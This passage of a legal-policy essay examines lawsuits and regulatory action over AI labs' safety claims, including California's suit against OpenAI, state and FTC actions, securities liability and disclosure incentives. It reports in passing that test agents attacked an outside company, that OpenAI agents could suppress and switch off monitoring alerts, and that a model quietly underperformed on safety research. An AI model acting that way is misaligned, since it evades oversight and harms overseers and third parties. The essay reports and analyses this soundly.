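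| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections in experiments and broke its own internal policies |

The exact wording of the assurances, which the complaint paraphrases in its introduction, will matter a great deal. If OpenAI promised "constant oversight", even a few unmonitored tests would make the claim false. But if it wrote only that it used "robust monitoring", it could argue that "robust" is a judgment and doesn't mean perfect.

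The state has good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring fell short. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the July attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI's own figure of 80, which it gave to the Attorney General's office, is harder to interpret. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. To judge the figure, the public would also need to know how many tests OpenAI had run.

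Some of the state's evidence dates from after the attack. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He also cites research, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both support the claim that the danger continues, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading, unless the company already knew of the problems when it gave them.

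Materiality may be the weakest part of the deception claim. The July attack harmed another company, not ChatGPT users, many of whom may not care how OpenAI tests unreleased models. Businesses that give OpenAI access to their systems have much more reason to care.

But the state can win without showing that anyone was misled. It also argues that the testing was unfair and that it was a public nuisance because the potential harm outweighed the social value of unsafe tests. If a court accepted only those arguments, the ruling would help make testing safer but would establish little about when a lab is liable for what it says.

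OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. In a longer version of the reply, OpenAI says it published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organizations affected and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also says it has cooperated constructively with the Attorney General, but the state accuses it of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

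A lawsuit can help resolve that dispute before any verdict, because a judge can order a company to hand over its internal records. This raises *p*, the chance that someone exposes an overstatement, in the earlier inequality G > p × L.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Those penalties could add up to the $200 million that the overstatement in the earlier example was worth. That would take 80,000 violations, and courts have counted more than that in other cases.

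In *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about pelvic mesh implants, the trial court found 275,195 violations in the company's instructions and marketing and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or about $344 million. The California Court of Appeal reduced the total to about $302 million because the state had not proved what salespeople said in conversation. A penalty for misleading statements by OpenAI could be enormous if a court counted every customer who received one, but would be small if it counted each statement once.

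### Other states, the FTC and four nonprofits

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, mostly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separately, but they shared lawyers and their complaints have many passages in common. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and assisted with violence or suicide.

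The states also accuse OpenAI of maintaining a façade of safety. Their examples include the app's age rating, which presented the app as suitable for children of 12 or 13, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The age rating is the more promising example for a plaintiff because it is a specific claim that parents see when choosing an app and that bears directly on their choice.

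Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties and orders against misleading claims. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want to limit the development of models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

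Florida sued first, in June. The suit's ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation and negligence, PPC Land (2026) reports. Florida also wants the court to bar OpenAI from "misrepresenting or staying silent" about ChatGPT's risks, in the words of the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). Barring silence would help because selective reporting usually involves no false statement, so an order against false statements alone would rarely cover it.

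The FTC opened its investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies in the summer and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). In October it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) confirmed. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency asked for marketing materials and for documents about incidents and safeguards.

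With all of these, investigators could compare what a company told its customers with what it knew at the time. The FTC may close an investigation without suing, and opening one doesn't mean it has found wrongdoing. Even if the FTC sues and wins, it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It more often gets an order against the company and can seek fines if the company violates that order.

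Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies on November 12, taking nearly the opposite approach to the states. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups accept the companies' warnings and use them as evidence. They quote Sam Altman on the end of the world and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". The groups argue that if the companies believe this and have no realistic plan to prevent it, a court must stop them.

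The nonprofits have to show that they lost money or property themselves. They may be able to, because the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement if it diverted staff and resources to respond to an unfair practice. They would still have to persuade a judge to restrain an entire industry because of harm that mostly hasn't happened yet. Much of the groups' material came from labs' frank warnings, and the labs' lawyers will notice that.

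### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement, including a prospectus for investors, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's prospectus includes the long list of risks already described, from behavior "resembling blackmail" to threats to humanity's existence. In a November 10 amendment quoted by the nonprofits, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

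Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim that Anthropic hid the danger, but they don't protect the company completely. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court ruled that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. An AI company would face the same problem if it warned that its models "could" break into outside systems when it knew they already had.

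Investors have some advantages over consumers, depending on which law they use.

| Law | Who can sue | Must they prove intent? | Must they prove reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The FTC | No | No |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The Attorney General and some other public lawyers | No | No |
| The same law | People who lost money or property | No | Yes, in deception cases |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Buyers of shares issued under the registration statement | No | Usually not |
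| Rule 10b-5 | Anyone who bought or sold the company's shares, and the SEC | Yes, or recklessness | Private investors must, but courts often presume it |

Under Section 11, investors can sue over a false or misleading statement of material fact in the registration statement. Anthropic couldn't defend itself by proving it had been careful, though its directors and the banks that sold the shares could. It also couldn't use the protection Congress gave company forecasts in 1995, which doesn't cover initial public offerings. Courts could still consider the warnings around a forecast.

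Investors would find it harder to sue over a claim that appears only in a system card. The card isn't part of the registration statement, so they would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and show that Anthropic knew the claim was false or was reckless about it. An investor would have little ground to complain that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 was too reassuring about the speed-up of AI research, since the updated prospectus contained a more alarming account. A customer who had seen only the card would have more reason to feel misled.

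The sums at stake are much larger than California's penalties. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion. If exposing a false safety claim in the registration statement cut the value of those shares by 10%, investors could claim about $8.1 billion. Even with a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss would be $405 million, about twice the $200 million gain in the earlier example. Shareholders usually settle for a small fraction of their losses, but for a newly listed company, securities law still comes closer than any AI statute to making a serious overstatement unprofitable.

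### Boeing's safe airplane

The SEC itself can also act against misleading safety statements, as it did against Boeing. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A month later Boeing said in a press release that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already found that a piece of flight-control software posed an ongoing safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it, but the press release mentioned neither fact.

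A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The next month Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told investors and reporters that nothing had slipped through when regulators certified the plane. The SEC said he and the company already knew of documents suggesting that Boeing had not told the regulators everything about the software. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

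Taken alone, "as safe as any airplane" sounds like puffery. It became a serious problem because Boeing had a specific internal finding that suggested otherwise. A lab that calls its model "our safest yet" could be in a similar position if its own testers had just reported a dangerous new failure. The SEC also relied on rules that require only negligence, so it didn't have to prove that Boeing intended to deceive.

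Boeing settled, so no court tested the SEC's argument. The payment was about 0.3% of the company's revenue that year. Several investigations exposed the gap between what Boeing said and what it knew, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people. A false statement about an AI model might not get the same scrutiny if nothing had visibly gone wrong yet.

### Safety documents in negligence cases

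People who sue over an injury don't necessarily have to show that a lab misled them. In a negligence case, they must show that the lab owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused them harm. The lab's safety documents can support either side's case.

Safety documents can show what a lab knew. If a system card reports that a model encourages delusions in 2% of test conversations (an invented figure), the lab can't easily argue later that such harm was unforeseeable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". Anyone harmed by a later, similar attack would quote that phrase. An outside auditor's report could also show what a lab knew, because it records what the auditor told the lab and when.

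The same documents can show a jury that the lab was careful, for example that it found a danger, tested several safeguards and delayed its launch. A lab that didn't test at all can say it didn't know of any danger, but the plaintiff will reply that a reasonable company would have tested.

Plaintiffs can also use a published policy to argue that a lab ignored its own standards. Breaking an internal rule doesn't prove negligence, since a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires, but many courts let juries consider the violation. The parties may then dispute what the rule meant, and a jury might have to decide whether its wording was ambiguous. Fortune reported that OpenAI called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous" when a watchdog accused the company of breaking it.

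Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a private injury suit, concerns a man with a serious illness who allegedly came to believe, after talking with ChatGPT, that medical care was unnecessary and possibly lethal. His lawyers cite OpenAI's public statements that the model had safeguards to spot medical crises and direct people to professionals, and say these safeguards failed him. One failure doesn't establish that the safeguards were missing or generally poor. His lawyers would need evidence of how often the safeguards failed and what OpenAI knew about the failures.

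The other case relies on something OpenAI didn't publish. A woman says a user stalked and threatened her while ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* lists her claims as negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. In the *Complaint* (2026), her lawyers say OpenAI has an internal flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" that appears in none of its system cards or safety documents. They infer that such conversations must be common on ChatGPT, but a company may build a filter for something very rare because it is extremely dangerous. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing, which bears on whether it took reasonable care.

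### Would labs say less?

If any admission could be used against it in a lawsuit, a lab might publish fewer of them. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models a similar problem among companies that report on their own environmental performance. A company can publish its good results and omit the bad ones, but an activist group may audit the company and punish it for the omission. In this model, companies with middling records are the most likely to greenwash, and under some conditions the threat of punishment makes a company disclose less.

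An example with invented figures shows why. Two labs have each run two safety tests, with one good result and one bad one. Readers expect good results from the first lab and bad results from the second, and they can't tell whether a lab that publishes nothing is hiding a failure or never ran the test. The table gives the value of each choice to each lab, in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Lab with a good reputation | Lab with a poor reputation |
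|---|---|---|
| Publish only the good result, with no penalty | 200 | 150 |
| Publish only the good result, with an expected penalty of 120 | 80 | 30 |
| Publish both results | 60 | 60 |
| Publish neither | 100 | 20 |

Without a penalty, both labs publish only the good result. With the penalty, the lab with the poor reputation publishes both results, because one success in two is better than people expected. But the lab with the good reputation publishes nothing, because readers already assume its models are safe and the full results would disappoint them. Doubling the penalty wouldn't help, because this lab has already stopped publishing the claim it applies to.

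The recent lawsuits give this worry a real basis. California cited OpenAI's October disclosure and its November research against it, and the nonprofits built their case on labs' warnings. OpenAI nevertheless kept publishing, and on November 4, three weeks after the eight states sued, it reported that one of its models had quietly done worse work on safety research. This is slight evidence against a sudden stop in disclosure, but OpenAI may have finished much of the work before the states sued, and lawyers could have a greater effect on next year's documents.

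Requiring labs to publish is the most direct answer, but a penalty for silence isn't enough by itself. In the example, it would only push the lab with the good reputation back to publishing its good result alone, which is still worth $80 million after the $120 million penalty, compared with $60 million for publishing both results. Publishing both becomes its best choice only if it expects to lose more than $40 million by staying silent and more than $140 million by publishing selectively. SB 53 already prevents large labs from launching a new frontier model without a report. It does less to stop them from reporting as little as possible, because a short, cautious summary can satisfy a duty to summarize results.

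A lab could also avoid learning things it would have to report. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that governments could encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which track their emissions. A company's silence then looks worse, because the public knows it has the figures. The equivalent for AI labs would be a required set of tests. If a lab left out a result, readers would know that it had run the test.

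Another answer is a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some penalties if it behaves in a specified way. American aviation has used one since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and pilots can't use it repeatedly within a few years. Courts apply a similar idea when a company makes its product safer after an injury. The injured person generally can't use the change to prove negligence, because allowing that could discourage companies from fixing hazards.

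SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements is a kind of safe harbor for statements that turn out to be wrong, but it gives a lab no particular reward for volunteering a failure. A legislature could reduce or waive the penalty for a misleading statement if the lab found the error itself, corrected it promptly and placed the correction as prominently as the original claim. Without the prominence requirement, a lab could avoid the penalty by putting the correction deep in a long document where few people would see it.

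A rule that protects labs when they disclose safety failures shouldn't exempt them from compensating people their products have injured. Disclosure afterward doesn't reduce those people's losses, and full immunity would give labs a reason to admit dangers instead of fixing them. The rule also shouldn't protect a lab that reports one failure while hiding a worse one. Detecting this would require comparing the disclosure with the lab's internal test records, so a legislature could protect only labs that give an outside auditor access to them.
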